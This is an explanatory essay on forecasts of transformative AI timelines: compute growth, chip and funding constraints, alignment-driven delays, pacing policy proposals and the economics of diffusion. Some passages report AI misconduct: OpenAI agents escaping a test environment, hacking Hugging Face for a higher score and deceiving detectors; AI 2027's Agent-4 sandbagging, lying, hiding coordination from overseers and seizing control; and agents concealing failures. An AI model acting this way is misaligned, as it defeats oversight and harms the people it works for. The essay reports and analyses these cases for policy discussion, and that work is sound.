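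Cotra's 2022 forecast gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The probability therefore rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. If 2040 passed without transformative AI, the chance for each following year would be about 2%, down from 6%. She reasoned that companies could raise spending on training quickly while it was low, but would find this much harder once they were spending tens of billions of dollars. Some readers thought the drop was too sharp, because it made sense only for someone fairly sure that growth in spending would slow around 2040.

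Recent versions of the argument put the slowdown much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) argues that investment and the research workforce can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so AI will either reach AGI by about then or improve much more slowly. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected growth in computing power to start slowing in about four years.

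According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most of the computing power for training, so companies can no longer speed up AI progress by expanding reinforcement learning faster than total training compute.

This argument supports an early peak in the forecast, but the height of that peak depends on how much more effective compute transformative AI needs. A conservative forecaster who thinks it needs a billion times as much can accept everything above and still expect nothing transformative by 2030. The expected slowdown also depends on AI not first making the economy grow fast enough to pay for continued expansion.

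### Closing a millionfold gap

Suppose transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training runs, a gap of six factors of ten. The number is only an illustration. For comparison, 80,000 Hours puts the increase between GPT-2 and GPT-4 at about 300,000-fold. The time needed to close the gap is

years = 6 / log₁₀(yearly growth in compute × yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

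If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and the gap closes in 5.3 years. If growth in computing power slows to 1.5-fold, closing the gap takes 9.2 years.

Epoch AI estimates that computing power for training the leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, the gap would close in 5.1 years, or between 4.8 and 5.6 across that range. The uncertainty about algorithms matters more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts their improvement at 2-fold to 6-fold a year, which would close the gap in 6.0 to 4.1 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of equal ability directly and gets a median of about 10-fold, which would close it in 3.5 years. However, the individual comparisons range from 2-fold to 400-fold,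 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

These calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when growth in computing power slows, but there is good reason to doubt this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put a decade of algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs the gain might be only 20-fold. Most of the gain at large scales came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that today's language models use, and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Improvements that help equally at every scale added only about 2.6-fold. If companies stopped building much larger models, they would miss the extra gains that a change like the transformer brings as training runs grow.

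Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give another reason, which is that researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computing power for experiments. If both kinds of computing power slow together, progress slows in proportion:

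growth of time horizon = constant × growth of computing power

Here growth means the rate of increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same rule to the millionfold gap more than doubles the slow case:

| Case | Compute growth a year | Algorithm growth a year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate for training | 5 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Original example | 4.5 | 3 | 5.3 |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 1.5 | 3 | 9.2 |
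| Algorithms slow with compute | 1.5 | 1.34 | About 20 |

When Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's own spending projections into the model, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after spending growth slows.

Their evidence for the model is limited but reasonable. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the algorithms stay roughly the same while training compute varies. Time horizons rose with compute at similar rates in both families, though the gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The model's weak point is its assumption that labour doesn't limit research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. Progress in 2026 also counts against a strict link between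 compute and time horizons. Time horizons were doubling every seven months when Whitfill and colleagues wrote, but in about half that time by November 2026. Epoch AI's figures give no sign that growth in computing power had doubled too.

A slowdown of this kind is enough to produce an early peak and a long tail. Take a forecaster who thinks the gap is equally likely to be any size from zero to twelve factors of ten. Let computing power grow 5-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold until the end of 2030. After that, computing power grows 1.5-fold and algorithms slow in proportion:

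| | With a slowdown after 2030 | Without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each year to 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| Chance in each year just after 2030 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Median | Spring 2035 | Early 2032 |
| 90% chance by | 2051 | Early 2036 |

The slowdown moves the median by three years but the 90% date by fifteen. The AI Futures Project cited slower growth in computing power and staff as one reason its own forecasts have a long tail, in replies to readers of its December 2025 model.

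### The supply of chips, power and money in late 2026

The aggressive case looks strongest in the figures for leading companies and for running agents. The conservative case looks stronger in the figures for the industry as a whole:

| Quantity | Growth a year | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | Early dates |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | Early dates |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | Early dates |
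| New chip capacity sold | 2.5-fold, down from about 6-fold in 2023 | Late dates |
| Big cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7-fold | Late dates |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Capacity to run agents has grown much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

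The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which helps companies train bigger models. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating site as of September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown in new chips since 2024, but these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia's products.

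The leading companies can grow faster than the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years and little room to increase their share further.

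After that, keeping up fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A slowdown wouldn't stop progress, though, because even constant spending keeps adding chips, and each generation is better than the last.

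This is the best evidence that input growth will slow around the end of the decade, which supports conservative forecasts for the years after 2030. It also implies that the leading companies can keep growing their inputs fast for several more years, which supports aggressive forecasts for the period before then.

Money could run short sooner. Mantell and Stewart report that the big cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use up savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

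The same five companies have promised to spend far more. By late October, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. These contracts make a sudden stop before 2028 less likely, but they would also leave the companies with enormous fixed costs if revenue disappointed, which could make any later slowdown sharper.

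AI developers vary a lot in how much they depend on investors. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI's figures fit the conservative case, since a company that loses more than it earns can expand only while investors are willing to fund it. Anthropic's figures suggest that customers may soon cover the cost of very rapid growth.

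Local opposition is a newer obstacle. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' complaints.

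A company that one town turns away can often build in another or go abroad, so these votes alone probably won't move a forecast by more than months. But companies need ever larger sites and more power, and results this one-sided could encourage state governments to set their own limits. Those limits would matter most around 2029 or 2030, when companies would need sites they haven't yet started to build.

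### Training, experiments and running copies

A company can use its chips to train a model, to run research experiments or to run copies of a finished model. These uses compete with one another, and a different one is likely to run short at each stage on the way to general intelligence:

| Stage | Use of computing power most likely to run short |
|---|---|
| Task-specific tools | None, at today's scale |
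| General assistants | Training |
| Agents | Training at first, then running copies |
| Systems that learn on the job | Running copies, if each user needs separate weights |
| Automated AI research | Experiments |
| General intelligence | Training to create it, running copies to spread it |

Agents already strain the supply of computing power. A single agent may work for hours and reread a long record of its own work, which takes much more computation than answering a question. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand was growing much faster than capacity and expected a shortage soon, especially for agents. The price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Epoch AI expected the best models to become more expensive while everyday users moved to smaller ones. That would slow the spread of agents more than it would slow research, because the companies that build the models can keep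 chips for their own research.

In *AI 2027*, which describes an aggressive pathway, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 take over the coding. If each copy needed one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, together they would use about an eighth of the computing power Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Even at five chips each, they would use less than two-thirds. Automated researchers would therefore have enough chips to run on, and the dispute is over whether they would have enough for their experiments.

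Erdil's pathway, in which AI spreads through the economy before it speeds up research, needs far more computing power. By the end of 2025, the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If every chip were used only to run one agent around the clock, the agents could do the work of roughly 84 million people with 40-hour weeks, or about half the American workforce. The true number of chips per agent could easily be ten times higher or lower, and it will fall as software improves.

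A tenfold shortfall would take a year and a half to make up if capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year. It would take two and a half years at the 2.5-fold growth of new chip capacity, and almost six years at 1.5-fold growth. A chip shortage could therefore delay widespread automation by a few years while the boom lasts, and by much longer if AI becomes capable enough only after the boom ends.

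## How alignment problems and policy could change the dates

A shortage of chips would slow AI down regardless of what anyone wanted. Problems with alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, could delay it in two other ways. An AI that cuts corners or hides its mistakes is less useful, so companies take longer to automate work with it. Companies and governments that fear misaligned AI may also choose to slow it down. The AI Futures Project's dates account to some extent for unreliable AI but not for a deliberate slowdown.

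### AI that people have to check

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, suggested that "epistemics and alignment" might delay the automated coder (AC). Epistemics here means how well a system works out what is true and reports it. Faults of this kind already hold down coding uplift, so a forecast that extends the uplift trend partly accounts for them. Halstead worried that trustworthiness and technical skill may be *complements*, so that more of one achieves little without more of the other. In that case, if skill grows faster than trustworthiness, uplift would follow the trend for a while and then flatten.

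Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes an engineer ten hours. An AI does it almost instantly, but it sometimes conceals a failure, so the engineer spends two hours checking. The uplift is 10 / 2 = 5, and better coding alone can't raise it. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 20 for AC, which leaves half an hour for checking. If checking time halves every year from August 2026, it will reach half an hour in August 2028, three months after the date Kokotajlo's inputs gave for AC. If it halves every two years, AC is delayed until August 2030.

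Developers can reduce the checking only if good behaviour carries over to work that was not covered in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. But training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score without improving its results on separate audits.

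Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account supports Halstead's concern, because engineers mostly need to trust an agent on unfamiliar work.

Aggressive forecasters can reply that commercial pressure will make developers fix whatever makes AI less useful. An agent that misreports its work loses its developer customers, and the developer has plenty of money to spend on the problem. If METR's estimate is right, these faults didn't stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, so the reply looks fairly good so far.

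But commercial pressure helps fix only the faults that somebody notices. Customers can't tell whether a model has become honest or has just learned which lies people catch, and training it on its known failures may teach it the second. Commercial pressure could therefore keep AC on schedule while leaving hidden misalignment in place, which would strengthen the case for slowing down deliberately.

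### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* shows what such a decision might look like. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, which does most of their research, is working against them. Tools that read its internal activity detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 also does better on some alignment research when the researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. The evidence is inconclusive, but somebody leaks it to the press, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do, with China's best project about two months behind.

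In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some extra training removes the warning signs. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. Superintelligence arrives within weeks, people hand it more and more control, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the committee stops Agent-4's copies from coordinating through a shared memory that people can't read, and brings in outside experts. They catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down. OpenBrain goes back to an older model and builds new systems that reason in readable English. The US government also gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' computing power, which keeps the country ahead of China. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, a delay of only months.

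The race ending of AI 2027 assumes that training can hide misalignment without fixing it, and that officials will choose to protect a two-month lead over acting on an inconclusive warning. The slowdown ending assumes that the warning comes while people can still act on it and that a few months are enough to align a superhuman system. AI 2027 calls its technical assumptions optimistic and does not endorse many of the actions in either ending.

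The committee's vote is hard to predict from trends in computing power or benchmark scores. The group leaves such decisions out of its dates because it thinks a date is more informative without a guess at how likely each degree of slowdown is. This is sensible, but readers who want to know when something will actually happen have to adjust the dates themselves. For example, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave for the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%. A reader who accepts that figure but sees a 20% chance that governments will impose a long slowdown first would put the actual chance at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

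### Delays that companies have chosen

An alignment failure interrupted training at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to get a higher score. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026), which reports a panel discussion, says that hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period and took steps to deceive anyone who might detect them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

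In the same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask for a pause. They explained that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic nevertheless did so on a small scale. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using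 a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

The six-week delay should make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) put the effect at a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep running smaller experiments in the meantime, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they learn.

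Waiting periods have a larger effect because they interrupt the feedback loop. Each time a company waits to use a new model, it has to do its research with an older one. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied until superintelligence, Lifland estimates that it would delay the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

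Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. It also covers only the delayed training run, and taking more than 100 people off model building should slow Anthropic further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead over its rivals, but the industry hardly slows down if those rivals carry on.

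Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the decision, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

### What governments have required

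Few government rules limit how fast companies can develop AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). A company could meet all these commitments and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

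State laws also concentrate on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers in New York will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires published frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, becoming the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These laws could still affect the dates indirectly. An audit or a prompt incident report might persuade a government to intervene, and officials can't enforce a limit on the pace of AI development without knowing what companies are doing.

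Export controls restrict China's access to advanced American AI chips, so they slow Chinese developers but not American ones. They also affect how long American companies could wait without losing their lead. Amodei estimates that these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. He wants to keep the controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chip controls that he supports. But the politics are difficult, and Tom Davidson notes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

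### Proposals to limit speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law with five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies) mainly provide information, though he also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. The other two, which include the 60-to-90-day wait, would control the pace directly.

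AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further and suggests several ways to slow American companies down:

- A temporary pause would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
- A milder rule might reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by secretly using that share to make their models more capable.
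- Companies could be allowed to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Independent assessors could estimate the risk of disaster at each company, which would have to stay below a set limit.

The group illustrates the last option with hypothetical numbers. If AI takes a year and a half to get from AC to TED-AI at full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover might be 75%. Regulation might reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The example reflects how little the group thinks the United States could achieve alone. The group also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones somewhat, because the American models they could copy or steal would be less advanced.

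The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues present as a recommendation, not a prediction. It centres on an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, both countries would send new AI chips only to data centres the other can inspect, and would track down existing chips and move them there too. Kokotajlo and colleagues think inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

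The two governments would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and use a great many of these AIs to work out how to align superintelligence. The plan's delay is ten years, compared with days or months for anything Anthropic has done or proposed.

*Plan A* argues that an agreement to stop AI development altogether probably wouldn't last, so it doesn't propose one. A nuclear arms control deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and even the long-lived treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after a few decades. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also reach superintelligence after somewhat more than ten years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter treaty that would forbid superintelligence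 until people can develop it safely. It acknowledges that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

The measures compare like this:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Under way | Yes, at one company for a few weeks |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 31 | No, it requires safety teams and audits |
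| State laws | In force in California, starting in January 2027 in New York and Illinois | No, they require disclosure, incident reports and some audits |
| Export controls on chips | Disputed in Washington | Yes, in China |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed | Yes, by a few months |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Proposed | Yes, by about ten years |

### A pause or more resilience

The case for a pause depends heavily on early dates. If SAR arrives in 2027, companies will have perhaps a year to learn how to align it, and a misaligned SAR would help design its own successors. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Lifland therefore wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, if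 China insisted on racing, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Amodei agrees that AI is advancing too fast but considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to give up its benefits, such as cures for major diseases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he explains why he supports slowing down now but saw little sense in it in 2023. The models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

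The two men disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If one or two more years are enough, waiting periods and the American lead over China might provide much of that time. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, far longer than any such lead, so he thinks the United States needs an international agreement. Nobody has good evidence for either estimate, though the mixed results on how alignment training carries over give some reason to doubt the shorter one.

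Others would put more effort into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand AI accidents and attacks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them, and governments can prepare for disease outbreaks. These measures are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2047, and they don't require China's agreement.

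Conservative forecasts make this approach more attractive because they leave time to carry it out. An article in Lawfare argues that if scientists and policymakers have more time, they won't need the desperate measures that some people recommend for winning a race to AGI by 2027. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a policy that works only if AI arrives late is risky because AI could arrive early. Better software security, for example, would help a lot against criminals who use AI, but much less against a superintelligence that had already gained control of its developer's computers.

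Some advocates of resilience also think society already restrains dangerous uses of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that safety rules, such as those for medical devices, keep adoption slow wherever mistakes would be serious. AI Futures Project disputes this, citing a very influential website that released an untested update to its AI. Even where such rules work well, they apply to the use of AI outside the company that built it, so they wouldn't slow a company that used its own model to do AI research.

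A government can pursue both resilience and a slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said companies might have to control the pace of AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. Resilience takes years to build, so people who expect transformative AI soonest have the most reason to want a slowdown as well.

### Whether later dates would be safer

Delay gives researchers more time to improve alignment and gives the public a say in what happens, but it may not be safer. Davidson objects to *Plan A* because a pause can also make AI progress much more abrupt when it resumes. Under the plan, data centre construction continues while software is held back. He compares the extra chips to dry tinder piling up in a city that is trying to keep out a fire, since they could speed up progress once the pause ends.

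The plan's own figures show how much the tinder matters. Its writers estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the growth in computing power)

Davidson works out from this what would happen if the agreement broke down. The first row below applies the same rule to a pause of one year, using the 2.6-fold growth in the world's AI computing power over the year to mid-2026:

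| When software progress resumes | Growth in computing power | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|
| After a one-year pause | 2.6 times | About six months |
| *Plan A* fails in 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| *Plan A* fails in 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

On these assumptions, a one-year pause delays superintelligence by only about six months, because the explosion starts a year later but takes half as long. Society gets an extra year of calm before the explosion but half as much time to react once it begins. The rule may exaggerate the problem, since nobody has tested it and real experiments can't all run at once. But the problem would get worse the longer companies kept adding chips. Companies would also know about better algorithms that the agreement barred them from using, and a company that broke the agreement could adopt them almost immediately.

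How much this matters depends on what would happen without a pause. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will happen anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it goes a hundred times faster. Someone who expects scarce computing power to prevent an explosion, and puts the risk at 10%, has much more to lose, because a pause that lets chips accumulate could create the explosion that the shortage would have prevented. Conservative forecasters therefore have the most reason to object to such a pause, even though many of them would welcome more time.

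The same thing could happen without any agreement. Suppose AI can't replace most workers until somebody discovers how to make it learn on the job, and this takes until 2040. Companies will have kept building data centres for 14 years, and the discovery could spread to all those chips within months. A late date is much safer if AI improves gradually than if it improves suddenly at the end.

*Plan A* tries to prevent a sudden race by putting America's data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival country could easily destroy them. Davidson doubts that either side would do so. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to wreck its own economy as well as America's and would still be behind in the race. If China hesitated for a few days, it might act too late.

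He would rather start by restricting chips and let software improve slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could build more data centres, but persuading anyone to demolish existing ones would be very hard. The drawback is that software gains may come from methods such as neuralese that make AI harder to monitor, while more computing power lets developers use large models with readable reasoning. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. In the comments on the plan's announcement, one critic objected that limits on chips would fail if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware.

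In its proposals for American regulation, the AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is worth more late in an intelligence explosion than earlier, because the danger is greater then and AI can help more with alignment. That seems to count against Lifland's call to pause immediately. He would answer that governments need years to negotiate and set up inspections, and that they can't count on having those years if they wait until the explosion has started.

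## From capable AI to a transformed economy

Someone can expect AI to match top experts in 2028, with no government slowing it down, and still expect fairly ordinary economic growth for another twenty years. Economic transformation also depends on what people, companies and governments do with AI.

Many economists hold roughly this view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and several other groups to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Under that assumption, the median economist still expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% otherwise. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. For comparison, the Morningstar article puts average growth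 in the postwar boom at about 4%.

The experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon it would arrive. The economists gave the imagined scenario only a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so they may not have thought hard about it.

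### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case for a slow transformation is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because new methods have to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sets the stages out roughly like this:

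| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation, meaning products | AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps | Models are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

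The last two stages make up *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use.

The first premise is that a capable model is a long way from a useful product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. The essay's more general claim, quoted in Second Thoughts' close reading *Lab vs. Life*, is that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles real professional work.

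The second is that people change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

The third concerns safety, because where mistakes are serious, a new tool must first build up a track record. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says diagnostic AI that matches human performance in research often needs another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics.

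The fourth is that organisations have to change before they get most of the benefit. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that American factories began to switch to electricity in the 1890s, but that electricity didn't overtake steam until about 1920 and the transition lasted until the 1940s. Factory owners gained little from just replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came from rearranging the whole building around many small motors.

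The fifth premise concerns how adoption affects invention. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to learn from real roads. If most work, like driving, has to be learned in the real world, slow adoption also slows invention.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can greatly surpass trained people at many important tasks, such as forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. On this view, no superintelligence will remove the other limits.

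The premises about adoption have the most historical evidence behind them. The fifth premise has held up poorly for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but it still describes driving and medicine fairly well. The last is the most speculative, but it matters less than it seems to because, as Second Thoughts points out, millions of copies of an AI working fast might have an enormous effect even if none was cleverer than a good human expert.

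The forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sympathetic to the thesis because GPT-5 had disappointed them, or less sympathetic because of a new breakthrough. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle the argument. Settling it requires evidence about use, jobs and output, which arrives years later.

### The November 2026 restatement

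Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), when they launched a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative technology, and say that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. They also say that institutions keep society stable but need serious reform.

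In their restatement, Narayanan and Kapoor take AI research by AI much more seriously. In September 2025, they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI. They barely discussed the possibility because they expected the main limits on AI to come from outside the technology, so that a better design couldn't remove them. By November 2026, they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and planned to test regularly whether agents could do open-ended AI research.

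Their first results supported their doubts, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's tests on its own work also suggest such a gap, while Claude Opus 5.5's results in choosing experiments are some evidence against it.

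The 2025 essay used the obstacles mainly to explain why change would be slow. The restatement calls them only a "starting point" and discusses how to remove them, for example by making drug testing faster. This was partly a change of emphasis, because Narayanan already wanted governments to promote diffusion. But it makes a late date less certain, since successful reforms would bring the date forward. The restatement's four central theses don't mention decades and omit the earlier claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea, so somebody who expects AGI in 2028 could accept all four.

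### AI that replaces whole workers

Aggressive forecasters reply that electricity is the wrong comparison, because a sufficiently capable AI could redesign the factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this disagreement the "diffusion crux". For the view that diffusion will be fast, it cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's idea that such systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment.

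AI that can replace a whole worker could fit into a company as a new employee does, by reading the documents, asking colleagues and using the existing software. Employers already know how to hire, and they could mostly avoid the staff retraining and changes in working practices that a new tool requires.

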